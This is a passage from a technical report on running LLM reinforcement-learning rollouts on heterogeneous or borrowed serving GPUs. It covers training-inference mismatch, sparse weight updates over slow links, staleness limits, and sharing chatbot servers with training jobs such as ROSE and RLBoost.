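Gao and colleagues then compared three rollout fleets of about equal cost on a mixture of tasks, each paired with 32 H800s for training. The first had 72 H800s, the second had 208 H20s, and the third had 64 H800s and 24 H20s, with the math and simple game tasks sent to the H20s. The mixed fleet finished each training step 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone. The H20-only fleet was the slowest because many agent tasks need frequent prefill.

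This matching can be crude and still work. Users of ROLLART declare the preferred chip for each type of task in advance. In Alibaba's production clusters, tasks tend to have either fewer than 5 turns or more than 10, and the pattern within a type stays stable during training. Splitting every request, with prefill on H800s and decode on H20s, gave smaller speedups on software tasks, of 3 to 5% for Qwen3-32B and 11 to 21% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. The split with three prefill servers and one decode server was slower than the others because the single decode server became a bottleneck.

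A company with a mixed fleet may therefore get the cheapest rollouts by running long-reasoning tasks on chips with high bandwidth and many-turn tasks on chips with fast arithmetic. The best choice also depends on the software. In the slime framework, as Chen and colleagues set it up, interrupted rollouts lose their KV cache, so each one starts again with a large prefill. Frequent interruptions would make an H20 less attractive even for tasks that are mostly decoding.

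### When the server and the trainer disagree

A server can have the right weights and still produce slightly wrong training data. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to differences between the server and the trainer in low-level code, order of additions and numerical precision. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The server might choose a token it gives a 30% probability, while the trainer, with identical weights, gives that token 27%, and serving at 8 bits widens the gap.

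RL depends on these probabilities. The rollouts come from a slightly different model than the one being updated, but the trainer treats them as if they came from the same one. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing the inference engine vLLM with one built to match the trainer exactly. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its reward on validation tasks fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the exact-match run climbed to 0.534. Both runs used a very simple RL method to make the cause clear, so systems with the corrections below should do better than the vLLM run.

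Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the mathematics. Let $q$ be the server's probabilities and $p$ the trainer's. For each possible next token, let $a$ be the expected advantage and $s$ the score, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more likely. The average update at a given point in the text is

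$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[a]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \text{Cov}_q(a, s)$$

The covariance term is the useful part because it favors tokens that do better than the alternatives. When $q$ equals $p$, the average score is zero and the first term disappears. Otherwise the first term remains and is called drift. Drift pulls the trainer's probabilities toward the server's when the rollout is going well and pushes them away when it is going badly, regardless of which token was better.

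One remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by $p/q$, capping the ratio so that rare tokens don't dominate. Score centering instead estimates the average score from the server's 128 most likely tokens and subtracts it. Li and colleagues tested both methods, with the cap set to 2, by training Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% when the server and trainer matched. The stale servers in the table kept their initial weights throughout.

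| Correction | 8-bit server, current weights | 16-bit server, stale weights | 8-bit server, stale weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Low precision did serious damage in this test, but a correction prevented almost all of it. Old weights were much harder to correct for. The model was tiny and the runs were short, but larger runs also use low-precision rollouts. Chen and colleagues call 8-bit rollouts with 16-bit training a common setup and used it for GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B.

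Other remedies reduce the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, including making the server's and trainer's calculations match bit for bit, and having both use FP16 instead of BF16. Both are 16-bit formats, but BF16 covers a wider range of numbers and rounds more coarsely. For mixtures of experts, the server can record which experts handled each token so that the trainer uses the same ones. Bit-for-bit matching is the least convenient option for a borrowed fleet, because the operator would have to change the software that also serves its users.

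Studies differ on whether the mismatch is mainly numerical. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it grows with noisy gradients as training goes on, and that lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) when responses suddenly get longer works better than importance sampling. Li and colleagues found that the numerical part stays roughly constant, but their runs lasted only 40 steps. The vLLM run described above did not start to fail until step 280, so their results don't rule out later growth.

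A serving fleet also has to return the probability of each token it chose, because importance sampling requires it. This probability must come from the distribution the server actually drew from. Chatbot servers often exclude unlikely tokens before drawing, which changes the probabilities. The server should also return tokens instead of text, as Li and colleagues point out, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence.

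### Whether old chips are too slow

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware, has raised another objection to using older serving chips. They generate rollouts slowly, and because a training run lasts only a few months, a company has to use larger batches and make fewer updates. Buying more of the same chips doesn't solve this, since each rollout still has to produce its tokens one after another.

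Let $L$ be the duration of a rollout, $T$ the length of the training run, $R$ the number of rollouts the fleet finishes per hour, and $k$ the number of updates the trainer may make while a rollout is in progress. Then

$$\text{updates} = \frac{kT}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{rollouts per update} = \frac{RL}{k}$$

Nesov argues that if rollouts take twice as long and the company doubles its fleet to keep $R$ the same, it gets half as many updates, each from a batch twice as large. The arithmetic is sound, but how much this matters depends on $L$ and $k$.

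Memory bandwidth sets the minimum time per token. In a large batch, the tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the chips must read almost every weight for each decoding step. Eight H200s can read 1 TB in 26 milliseconds. A model with 10 trillion weights would need at least nine such servers. In the simplest arrangement, each server holds some of the layers and a token passes through the servers in turn, which takes 260 milliseconds. The table assumes one update per rollout and rollouts of 46,000 generated tokens, the length of the longest responses in a production run that Gao and colleagues describe.

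| Model and chips | Minimum time per token | Minimum time per rollout | Most updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 8 H200s | 26 ms | 20 minutes | 6,500 |
| 10 trillion weights, 72 H200s | 260 ms | 3.3 hours | 650 |
| 10 trillion weights, 72 Rubin GPUs | 6.3 ms | 5 minutes | 27,000 |

For the larger model, the Rubin rack is about 41 times as fast as the same number of H200s. Its memory accounts for a factor of 4.6, and its links account for the remaining factor of 9 because they let all 72 GPUs work on the same layer at once. Actual speeds would be lower in every row, especially the last, where communication between chips would take much of the time. A company could also narrow the gap by spreading each layer's experts across the H200 servers, if the network between them is fast enough.

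Nesov's objection is therefore strong if the model is much too large for one group of fast-linked chips, but weak if it fits. It isn't clear that 6,500 updates, or even half as many, would be too few. The exact-match run on Qwen3-30B-A3B was still improving after several hundred. The larger batches also aren't entirely wasted, because hard tasks need large groups of attempts to give a strong signal.

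Rollouts can take a long time even on newer chips. One rollout in Chen and colleagues' run on GB300s took 7,500 seconds, with a limit of 128,000 tokens. $L$ also includes time spent waiting for tools.

Allowing more staleness would permit more updates in the same time, but each would be less useful. At 7,500 seconds per rollout, one update per rollout gives about 1,000 updates in 90 days. Chen and colleagues' limit of 16 updates of staleness, which they used in other runs, would allow about 16,600. In ROLLART, raising the limit from one update to two slightly slowed progress late in training, and the best limit between one and six shortened the average step by a factor of at most 1.22. Gao and colleagues kept the limit at one.

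Slow chips and slow delivery of weights both make a rollout older by the time it reaches the trainer. If a rollout may be at most four updates old and the server received its weights two updates late, the server has only two updates left in which to generate it. An old chip that is fast enough next to the trainer could therefore be too slow at a distant site, where weights take longer to arrive.

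## Getting new weights to distant servers

Finished rollouts contain far less data than new weights, as seen in the DeepSeek-R1 figures. This difference matters most when the serving site is far from the trainer.

Each update of the trillion-weight model from the previous section uses 512 rollouts of 50,000 tokens, or 25.6 million tokens in total. At four bytes for each token and four more for its probability, the rollouts take up about 205 MB. A link of 1 Gbps (a billion bits per second, or an eighth of a gigabyte) can carry that in under two seconds. If the server also sends a record of which experts handled each token, and the model uses 8 experts in each of 60 layers, one byte per choice adds 12 GB per update. That is still small compared with the weights, which take up 1 TB at one byte each.

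| Link | Full copy (1 TB) | Sparse update (50 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbps | 40 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 20 Gbps | 400 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 Gbps | 8,000 seconds (over two hours) | 400 seconds |

The last column is for a sparse update, which sends only the weights that changed since the last version. It is calculated on the assumption that 1% of the weights change and that each takes five bytes to send, four for its position and one for its new value. These figures are illustrative, and all the times are calculated for a perfect link.

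Whether 400 seconds is too long depends on how often the trainer produces new weights. If it produces them every five minutes, a link needs about 27 Gbps to deliver every version in full, but only 1.3 Gbps to deliver each as a sparse update. On a slower link, the servers have to skip versions or wait. Weight transfer is therefore the main network limit on using a distant site for rollouts.

### Hiding the wait and avoiding duplicate copies

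In the simplest arrangement, the trainer and every rollout server stop while new weights overwrite the old ones, and none resumes until the slowest server has finished. This can waste a lot of GPU time even inside one data center. In *When Shards Fly*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a report on an earlier system in which GPUs spent up to 27% of production time waiting for weights.

The first remedy is to overlap the transfer with generation. The server keeps producing rollouts with its old weights while the new ones arrive in its ordinary memory, then pauses briefly to move them onto the chips. A full copy of the example model needs 1 TB of spare memory, which would fit in the machines Ye and colleagues used at ByteDance, since they have 1.8 TB each. Overlap removes most of the idle time, but the weights arrive no sooner, so rollouts generated during the transfer still come from an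 old model.

A second remedy is to send each chip only its own part of the model. Many systems assemble complete weights at the trainer and then broadcast them to every rollout chip, which keeps its slice and discards the rest. If eight chips share one copy of a 1 TB model, the broadcast delivers 8 TB when 1 TB would be enough. The trainer and the servers usually divide the model differently, so the system has to work out which parts of the trainer's weights match each server's slices. In ROSE, Gao and colleagues automated this matching, so that each server fetches only the slices it needs.

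The third remedy matters most for a large site. If 100 servers each fetch 1 TB from the trainer over a shared 200 Gbps link, the transfers take over an hour in total. If one server fetches the weights and the others copy them over the site's internal network, the link to the trainer carries only 1 TB, which takes 40 seconds.

In ByteDance's TensorHub, a central server keeps a list of which machines hold which version of the weights and directs each request to a nearby copy. When a new version appears, the first rollout server at the far site fetches it over the long link. The other servers there keep using their old weights until that copy is complete, then copy the new weights from the first server. The first server can also receive the weights into ordinary memory in the background.

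Ye and colleagues tested this with a model of 9 billion weights, using 16 training GPUs in one data center and 8 rollout GPUs in another. Only ordinary networking, at 200 Gbps per machine, connected the two. Each copy of the model ran on two rollout GPUs, so the rollout data center needed four copies.

| Method | Wait per GPU, first copy | Wait per GPU, other three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy crosses the long link | 7.8 s | 7.8 s |
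| One copy crosses, the rest are local | 2.5 s | 0.45 s |
| Same, with background fetching | 0.21 s | about 0.45 s |

Sending only one copy across the link cut a full training step from 68 seconds to 60, so nearly all of the original wait had been lengthening the step. The model is very small by current standards, and its two slices hold about 20 GB. Moving that in 2.5 seconds is 8 GB/s, about a third of the link's theoretical capacity. At that rate, 1 TB would take around two minutes, instead of 40 seconds at full capacity.

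### Sending only the changes

All three remedies still move at least one full copy to each site. A sparse update avoids this. The trainer compares the new weights with the previous version and sends only the values that changed, along with their positions. The server writes those values over the old ones and ends up with exactly the same weights as a full copy.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync* (a different group from the OpenRLHF team), give the saving. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of weights that changed, $b_v$ the bytes per value and $b_i$ the bytes per position. A sparse update is then smaller than a full copy by a factor of

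$$\frac{b_v}{\rho\,(b_v + b_i)}$$

So when 1% of the weights change, an update with 16-bit values and four-byte positions is 33 times smaller than the full set of weights, rather than 100 times. For the 8-bit model in the table above, it is 20 times smaller. Compression recovers much of the difference. Because the list is in order, the trainer can replace each position with its gap from the previous one, which usually fits in two bytes or fewer. Using these gaps and ordinary data compression, Hu and colleagues calculate that updates are 60 to 101 times smaller for four models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

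They timed the uncompressed version on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, using 64 H100s for training and 64 for rollouts. With the cluster's fast networking turned off, delivery took 45.6 seconds for full weights and 2.26 seconds for sparse updates. They project that sparse updates would cut delivery time for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, from nearly five minutes to about 10.5 seconds. Each update for that model would be 31 GB, in line with the 50 GB assumed here for a trillion weights.

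Skipping the parts of the model that did not change doesn't work, even in a mixture of experts, because the changes are scattered almost everywhere. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hu and colleagues found that each update changed at least one weight in about 94% of the model's weight matrices, and that 98% of the expert matrices changed in every one of ten consecutive updates.

### Why so few weights change

Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights in every layer stayed the same from one training step to the next. They attribute this to training methods that limit how much the model changes, such as conservative update rules and a penalty for drifting from a reference model (the KL penalty). Other researchers think rounding is the main cause.

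The trainer keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, but the rollout servers receive a rounded version, usually in BF16. Near 0.01, a typical size for a weight, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. A single update moves the master copy by about 0.000003, so it may take ten updates in the same direction before the rounded value changes. The small changes aren't lost, because they accumulate in the master copy.

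Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, turn this into a rule. The Adam optimizer scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a weight usually moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, whether its gradients are large or small. A BF16 weight $w$ changes only if the movement is larger than about $|w|/256$. One update is therefore likely to show only in weights for which

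$$|w| < 256\,\eta$$

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 0.0008. In the five models examined, 95 to 98% of the weights are larger than that. The measured share of unchanged weights was even higher, about 99%, partly because gradients that keep changing direction cancel out.

The two explanations make different predictions. If the KL penalty were the main cause, removing it should make many more weights change. Miahi and Belilovsky set the penalty to zero and still found about 99% unchanged. (They kept clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, so this does not rule out every conservative rule.) The number format is more decisive. Hu and colleagues compared the weights before and after each update in four formats, again for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

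| Format of the weights | Share that changed per update |
|---|---|
| FP32 (the master copy) | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Nearly every weight moved in the master copy, so the small number of changes in BF16 comes from rounding. Holding the model back would have limited the changes in every format. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B, where only 1.27% of the weights that moved in the master copy also changed in BF16.

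ROSE's account still has some merit. Rounding hides the updates only because they are small, and they are small because RL tends to become unstable with larger ones. Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. In addition to rounding and limits on step size, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) cites the structure of the pretrained model, which steers updates toward some weights more than others. Hu and colleagues found that the same positions tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update, about 72% of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier one.

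This shows operators what could make sparse updates stop working. For the 8-bit model in the first table, assuming 1% is probably cautious. At 0.07%, the update would be about 3 GB instead of 50 GB, plus the scaling factors that 8-bit formats store for each block of weights.

### When sparse updates stop working

More weights change when the learning rate is higher or the servers use a more precise format. The optimizer matters too. Miahi and Belilovsky's argument relies on Adam's limited step size, and they warn that it may not hold for others such as Muon. A lab that trains with a different optimizer should measure its own updates before planning to rely on a slow link.

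Changes also accumulate when a server misses versions, though slowly at first. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, over 98% of the weights were still the same after eight updates, so a server that takes every eighth version receives far less data than one that takes all eight. Over a whole training run, many more weights can change. *The Path Not Taken* compared a finished 1.5-billion-weight model, NV-ProRL-v2, with the model it started from and found only 36.3% of the weights unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, Ruan and colleagues measured a sparse update at 202 MB and a full copy at 15.6 GB, so a server more than about 77 updates behind should fetch a full copy instead of replaying the missed updates one by one.

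In ROSE, sparse transfer began to lose its advantage once about 20% of the weights had changed, because of the position data and the time spent packing and unpacking. For 8-bit weights with four-byte positions, the saving in the formula above also falls to zero at 20%. Normal RL updates change a far smaller share of the weights. The exception is training with a small adapter, a set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Nearly every adapter weight changes at each update, but adapters are small enough to send whole.

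A server must also apply a sparse update to the correct earlier version, or its new weights won't match any version. AuroraRL, which Ruan and colleagues built for rollouts over ordinary internet links, labels each update with the version it builds on, and a server rejects the update if that isn't the version it has. Miahi and Belilovsky send the new values instead of the amounts to add, because repeated addition can introduce rounding errors.

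### Tests on slow links

Gao and colleagues tested ROSE's weight transfers between 16 training GPUs and 16 serving GPUs. They started with a 200 Gbps link and slowed it in stages to 1 Gbps. In both methods below, each GPU received only its own part of the model.

| Model | Method | At 200 Gbps | At 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Full weights | 31 s | 109 s |
| Qwen3-8B | Sparse update | 7 s | 39 s |
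| Qwen3-32B | Full weights | 96 s | 584 s |
| Qwen3-32B | Sparse update | 21 s | 89 s |

Sparse updates were 2.8 to 6.6 times faster. At 5 Gbps, they still arrived within 10 seconds for the smaller model and 30 seconds for the larger one. Because the transfers overlapped with other work, they lengthened training by at most 5%.

The times at 200 Gbps are surprisingly long. The larger model takes up about 64 GB, which the link could carry in under 3 seconds, yet the full transfer took 96. Most of that time must have gone into preparing, storing and loading the weights, and a faster link would not have helped. If a 1 TB model moved at the same rate, about 0.7 GB/s, it would need 25 minutes instead of the ideal 40 seconds. TensorHub's 8 GB/s shows that better software can do much more with a similar link. At 1 Gbps, the link itself becomes the limit. (The 109 seconds for Qwen3-8B is less than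 a single 1 Gbps link would need for 16 GB, so the cap probably applied to each machine separately.)

AuroraRL's main tests used much worse connections. Ruan and colleagues put the trainer in the United States and the rollout servers in Canada, connected by a link that varied between 0.5 and 1 Gbps. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on math problems, using up to 6 H100s for training and 12 A100s for rollouts. They compared AuroraRL with PrimeRL, Prime Intellect's training software, which sent the full weights at every step. For the 8-billion-weight model, five training steps took 15 minutes 48 seconds with PrimeRL and 5 minutes 9 seconds with AuroraRL.

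Across the three models, AuroraRL's throughput was within 1.31 to 8.91% of the estimated throughput of a single data center with very fast links. The estimate uses timings from AuroraRL's own runs, but replaces the long-distance transfer time with that of a fast local transfer. The comparison isolates the slowdown caused by distance, but it is weak evidence of how a real single-site system, with its own chips and schedule, would perform.

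In a separate test with only the 4-billion-weight model, Ruan and colleagues spread four rollout GPUs over one to four regions, starting with Canada and then adding Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. AuroraRL's throughput fell by 13.7% from one region to four. The throughput of PrimeRL with full weights fell from 7,137 tokens per second to 1,219, because every step had to wait for the slowest link.

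Distant training can work even when delivery is slow. Prime Intellect showed this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, the first globally distributed RL run for a model of 32 billion weights. It sent full copies of 62 GB, and according to Miahi and Belilovsky each delivery took 14 minutes on average, which works out to about 0.6 Gbps. At that rate, an update 100 times smaller would take about 8 seconds.

Miahi and Belilovsky later used sparse updates with rollout servers spread around the world. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each, one on math and one on short programming tasks. The average update was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and both models improved steadily.

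Most of these long-distance runs involved math or other short problems, where a rollout is a single answer. ROSE's tests used agents, but only on simple games and household tasks. The kind of task probably has little effect on the size of an update, since Hu and colleagues found that 0.70% of weights changed per update in agent training and about 0.60% in the other four kinds of RL they tried. The lack of evidence on very large models is a bigger gap. Cursor trains a trillion-weight coding agent across several regions by sending changes in the weights, but Hu and colleagues list no published transfer time for it.

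### Training on rollouts from older weights

If the servers keep generating while new weights are being transferred, they generate some data with stale weights. The mildest form of this asynchronous training allows a lag of one update. While the trainer learns from one batch, the servers generate the next with the weights they already have. The transfer then adds no delay as long as it finishes before the servers finish their batch.

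AuroraRL gives no new work to a server whose weights are more than one version behind, and its trainer rejects rollouts from the wrong version. A slow link therefore leaves chips idle. A system with a looser limit on the age of weights keeps those chips busy but trains on older data.

New weights may arrive while a long rollout is still in progress. The server can finish the rollout before switching weights, as AuroraRL does, or it can perform an in-flight update, in which it pauses, switches weights and continues the same rollout. After an in-flight update, the rest of the rollout comes from a newer model than the earlier part.

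After an in-flight update, the KV cache still holds results from the old weights. To make the results consistent, the server has to reprocess each rollout's text so far. For a rollout that has reached 50,000 tokens, this takes the 8 H200s of the earlier example about 2 seconds at 30% of their peak speed. A server with 16 such rollouts would lose half a minute at every update. It can avoid the delay by keeping the old cache, but it then generates text by combining the new weights with results from the old ones.

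The amount of staleness a run can tolerate is much less certain than the time a transfer takes. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 800 steps with different staleness limits and tested it on two sets of math problems. The scores for a limit of one come from PrimeRL with full weights, and AuroraRL's scores were almost identical.

| Staleness limit | Math500 (one attempt) | AIME 2024 (best of 16 attempts) |
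|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| 2 updates | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| 4 updates | 89.0% | 63.0% |

They conclude that a larger lag is the main cause of the lower scores. The AIME result is consistent with this, but the test has only 30 problems, so the top and bottom rows differ by about three problems. On Math500, a limit of four did slightly better than a limit of two.

Other runs have tolerated more staleness. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended limit of eight updates from Khatri and colleagues. In their own experiments, several trainers each made a number of updates independently before the rollout servers received new weights. Qwen models stayed stable with eight updates between deliveries, but Llama-3.2-3B became unstable above four. The trainers' weights also diverged between deliveries, so staleness may not be the only cause of the instability. Chen and colleagues set a higher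 limit of 16. Li and colleagues' servers never received new weights, and even corrections could not fully rescue training.

No single limit fits all of these results. The learning rate affects how much each update changes the model, and corrections such as importance sampling reduce the damage. A limit of four to eight looks like a reasonable starting point for a new run, but a company would have to test it on its own model.

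### How transfer time becomes staleness

Let $D$ be the time it takes to deliver new weights, $U$ the time between updates and $L$ the length of a rollout. The weights are already $D$ old when they arrive. The server then keeps them until the next version arrives, which takes another $U$, or another $D$ if the link is the bottleneck. A rollout that starts just before the switch takes $L$ more to finish. Its staleness, counted in updates, is then roughly

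$$\frac{D + \max(D, U) + L}{U}$$

This applies to the stalest rollouts and excludes any time they spend waiting at the trainer. Suppose the trainer updates the trillion-weight model every 5 minutes and a rollout takes 20 minutes. Even a server right beside the trainer, with almost no transfer time, would produce rollouts up to 5 updates old.

| Link | Staleness with full copies | Staleness with sparse updates |
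|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbps | 5.1 updates | 5.0 updates |
| 20 Gbps | 6.7 updates | 5.1 updates |
| 1 Gbps | 57 updates | 6.7 updates |

For long agent rollouts, distance adds little staleness unless the link is very slow. Even sending full copies of the weights at 20 Gbps adds fewer than two updates of staleness, because the rollout takes three times as long as the transfer. With a staleness limit of eight updates, delivery could take up to 10 minutes, which requires about 13 Gbps for full copies and 0.7 Gbps for sparse updates. Even a server next to the trainer could not meet a limit of four unless it used in-flight updates or the trainer made fewer, larger weight updates.

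Transfer delays matter much more when rollouts are short. If updates and rollouts both take one minute, a nearby server's rollouts are at most 2 updates old. Sending full copies of the weights over 20 Gbps would raise that maximum to 14, while sending sparse updates would keep it at about 2.3. In this respect, the math runs above, with their short steps, are a harder test of the network than long agent tasks would be.

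The formula uses ideal transfer times, but ROSE's measurements show that real transfers can take much longer. If software overhead stretched a full transfer to 25 minutes, staleness in the long-rollout example would reach 14 updates even on a 200 Gbps link. A company with fast links between its sites may therefore gain more from better transfer software than from more bandwidth. Interruptions also add staleness. If a server pauses a rollout for 10 minutes to serve live users, the rollout is two updates staler when it reaches the trainer.

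## Borrowing servers without slowing the chatbot

A company can lend a serving chip to training only while chatbot users don't need it. These chips sit idle for two reasons. Demand falls at night, so whole servers go unused for hours (the daily trough). Operators also keep some capacity free at the busiest hour, in case many requests arrive at once (the burst reserve).

The burst reserve protects users from long waits, even though it looks like waste. Dorsey and Kafonek, who run GPUs at Runway, a company that makes video-generation models, give an example in *Borrowing the Night* (2026). Suppose 100 GPUs each finish one request per second and 95 requests arrive per second. If arrivals jump to 110 per second for two minutes, 1,200 requests pile up. When arrivals return to 95 per second, the GPUs clear the backlog at only 5 requests per second, which takes another four minutes. In the standard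 model of random arrivals, the average wait grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the GPUs are busy, so going from 90% to 95% busy doubles the average wait.

A training job can borrow servers that are idle during the daily trough for hours and return them on a schedule. Borrowing the burst reserve takes a different method because the job has to return those servers within a fraction of a second and without warning.

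### Lending whole servers at night

DeepSeek ran inference on all of its servers during the busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. In the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time, its V3 and R1 models occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, according to DeepSeek figures reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Each server had eight H800 GPUs.

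DeepSeek's peak server use exceeded its average by 51.25 servers, or 18% of the peak. That difference is about 9,800 GPU-hours a day, worth nearly $20,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek used to estimate its costs. The spare capacity is also concentrated in part of the day. If all of it fell within eight hours of the night, DeepSeek would have had about 154 servers to spare then, more than half of its peak number.

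The 18% comes from one day at one company, and DeepSeek did not say what share went to rollouts. The figure also leaves out any spare capacity on the servers that were still answering users. Paying customers may already have filled part of the trough, because DeepSeek introduced night discounts of 50% on V3 and 75% on R1 the day before the measurements began, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025).

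Demand falls further in other records. In a 24-hour record of requests to a Microsoft service, which Gao and colleagues used to test ROSE, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average request rate. If the number of servers in use could match the request rate exactly, an average of 41% of peak capacity would be free. At Runway, demand can fall to less than half its peak. The company has users around the world, but its traffic follows North American working hours, peaking at about 9 a.m. Eastern time and reaching its low at about 8 p.m.

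Runway's system divides the week into five time windows, such as weekday nights and weekday mornings, and fixes the number of GPUs for each model in each window. It chooses the numbers from the past week's minute-by-minute request arrivals, adding GPUs one at a time, each to the model whose queue needs it most. It then replays the arrivals in a simulation, stops adding GPUs when 98% of requests to every model would start within their target time, and leaves the remaining GPUs for research.

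Runway keeps research and production in separate clusters, so moving a server between them means taking it down and rebuilding it, which takes 20 to 60 minutes. Dorsey and Kafonek accept this delay because the separation prevents a faulty research job from bringing down the service for customers and lets researchers safely try new drivers and networking software. Because of the delay, the controller has to move servers before demand changes. Moving a server out and back would take up 40 minutes to 2 hours of an eight-hour loan, or 8 to 25% of the time.

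Jobs on the movable servers are preemptible. When production needs a server back, the system evicts the job and returns it to the queue, even in the middle of a long training run. Each research team's guaranteed share stays on other servers that never move.

Runway's experience is good evidence that a company can lend serving GPUs every night without harming its service. Dorsey and Kafonek report that users' queues became shorter, because the new schedule also distributed the GPUs better among the models. But video requests already wait in queues, so a forecast off by a few minutes does less harm than it would to a chatbot. Dorsey and Kafonek also don't identify the research jobs as RL.

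### Keeping the work when a server leaves

Borrowed servers suit rollouts better than most training, because rollout servers work independently and losing one doesn't stop the others. Losing a server is still a problem if its unfinished rollouts are lost too. Suppose the operator takes a server back at random, once an hour on average. A five-minute rollout would finish undisturbed 92% of the time, but a two-hour rollout only 14% of the time. A system that threw away interrupted rollouts would waste a lot of work and train mostly on short tasks.

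*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by storing the text outside the server. A central manager receives each token as the server generates it. If the server disappears, the manager sends the prompt and the tokens so far to another server, which processes them in a single prefill and continues generating. A server that joins in the middle of a training step fetches the current weights by itself, so the others don't have to wait. The trainer's own chips also generate rollouts at the start of each step, while the servers receive the new weights, and then hand any unfinished rollouts to the servers.

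The tests used spot instances, cloud machines that the provider rents out cheaply and can take back at any time. Wu and colleagues use hourly prices of $2.66 for a spot H100 and $10.47 for a reserved one. They kept 8 reserved H100s for training models with 8 and 14 billion weights, and 16 for a model with 32 billion. To these they added spot instances with two H100s each.

| Model | Throughput compared with reserved GPUs alone | Gain in tokens trained per dollar |
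|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.66 times | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.97 times | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.51 times | 28% |

To make the tests repeatable, Wu and colleagues replayed three two-hour segments of a real record of spot availability. The tasks were math problems with answers of up to 14,000 tokens, so moving a rollout to another server never required more than one fairly short prefill. An agent's rollout can be much longer, but its environment normally runs on a separate machine and survives when the rollout server is lost.

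Several labs already use similar methods for large models. *PEARL* lists a preemptible rollout service for DeepSeek-V4, spot GPUs at ByteDance's Seed team, and rollouts on idle servers at Prime Intellect and in the training of Kimi. These examples support the claim that rollouts can run on machines that are only available intermittently. They are weaker evidence about borrowing servers from a chatbot, because idle servers in a shared cluster may never have served users.

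### Sharing a chip within the same second

Moving whole servers between the chatbot and training works for the trough in chatbot traffic, but it is far too slow for the reserve kept for bursts. In three five-minute stretches of the Microsoft record, traffic in the busiest second was 1.6, 1.7 and 4.2 times the average for its stretch. Loading a model and starting its software takes tens of seconds, which is far too long to keep a user waiting for a reply.

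Gao and colleagues built ROSE to avoid this reloading. It keeps the users' model and the rollout model on the same GPUs, and works as follows:

1. The operator installs the rollout model on the serving machines in advance. While dormant, it takes up no more than 2 GB of GPU memory. When a training run needs help, ROSE picks the serving GPUs whose KV caches have been emptiest, over the past hour for instance, and loads the rollout weights onto them. This takes up to 5 seconds for a model with 32 billion weights.
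2. The two models take memory for their KV caches from a common pool. ROSE limits the rollouts' share and keeps a margin for users, for example 20% of the GPU's memory.
3. Only one model computes at a time, and users' requests go first. A rollout may run only if it would not make any user's request miss its latency target.
4. If a burst of requests starts to fill the margin, ROSE immediately halves the rollouts' memory limit. It drops the rollout requests that no longer fit and sends them to other GPUs. The limit stays at the lower level until the next training step, so that memory doesn't keep moving back and forth.
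5. If a rollout makes no progress for a set time, such as 2 seconds, ROSE moves it to another GPU.

Step 3 depends on a calculation that ROSE repeats continually. For a user's request that is waiting for prefill, the time to spare is

$$\text{spare time} = (\text{arrival time} + \text{target}) - \text{now} - \text{predicted prefill time}$$

If the target is 500 milliseconds, the request arrived 100 milliseconds ago, and its prefill should take 150, the GPU has 250 milliseconds to spare. ROSE uses the smallest spare time among all the waiting requests, and splits the rollouts' prefill into small pieces (512 tokens, for example) that can fit into short gaps. On the machines that decode, it does the same calculation, counting from each user's last token.

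ROSE also keeps a rollout's KV cache on the GPU for about 10 seconds after each action, since environments usually reply within that time. An agent that waits several minutes for a test suite would lose its cache and have to repeat the prefill. In a test with the smaller model, extending the limit to 100 seconds did not make rollouts faster, and it raised users' wait for the first token from 338 to 492 milliseconds, just under the target of 500.

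### Did users notice?

Gao and colleagues compared ROSE with two simpler methods. One uses ServerlessLLM to switch GPUs between the two models. The other, Prism, lets several models share a GPU but does not treat rollouts differently enough from users' requests. The table shows 99th-percentile latencies, meaning that 99% of requests had this latency or lower. Each cell lists the result for the smaller pair of models (7 billion weights for users, 8 billion for rollouts), then the larger pair (32 billion each).

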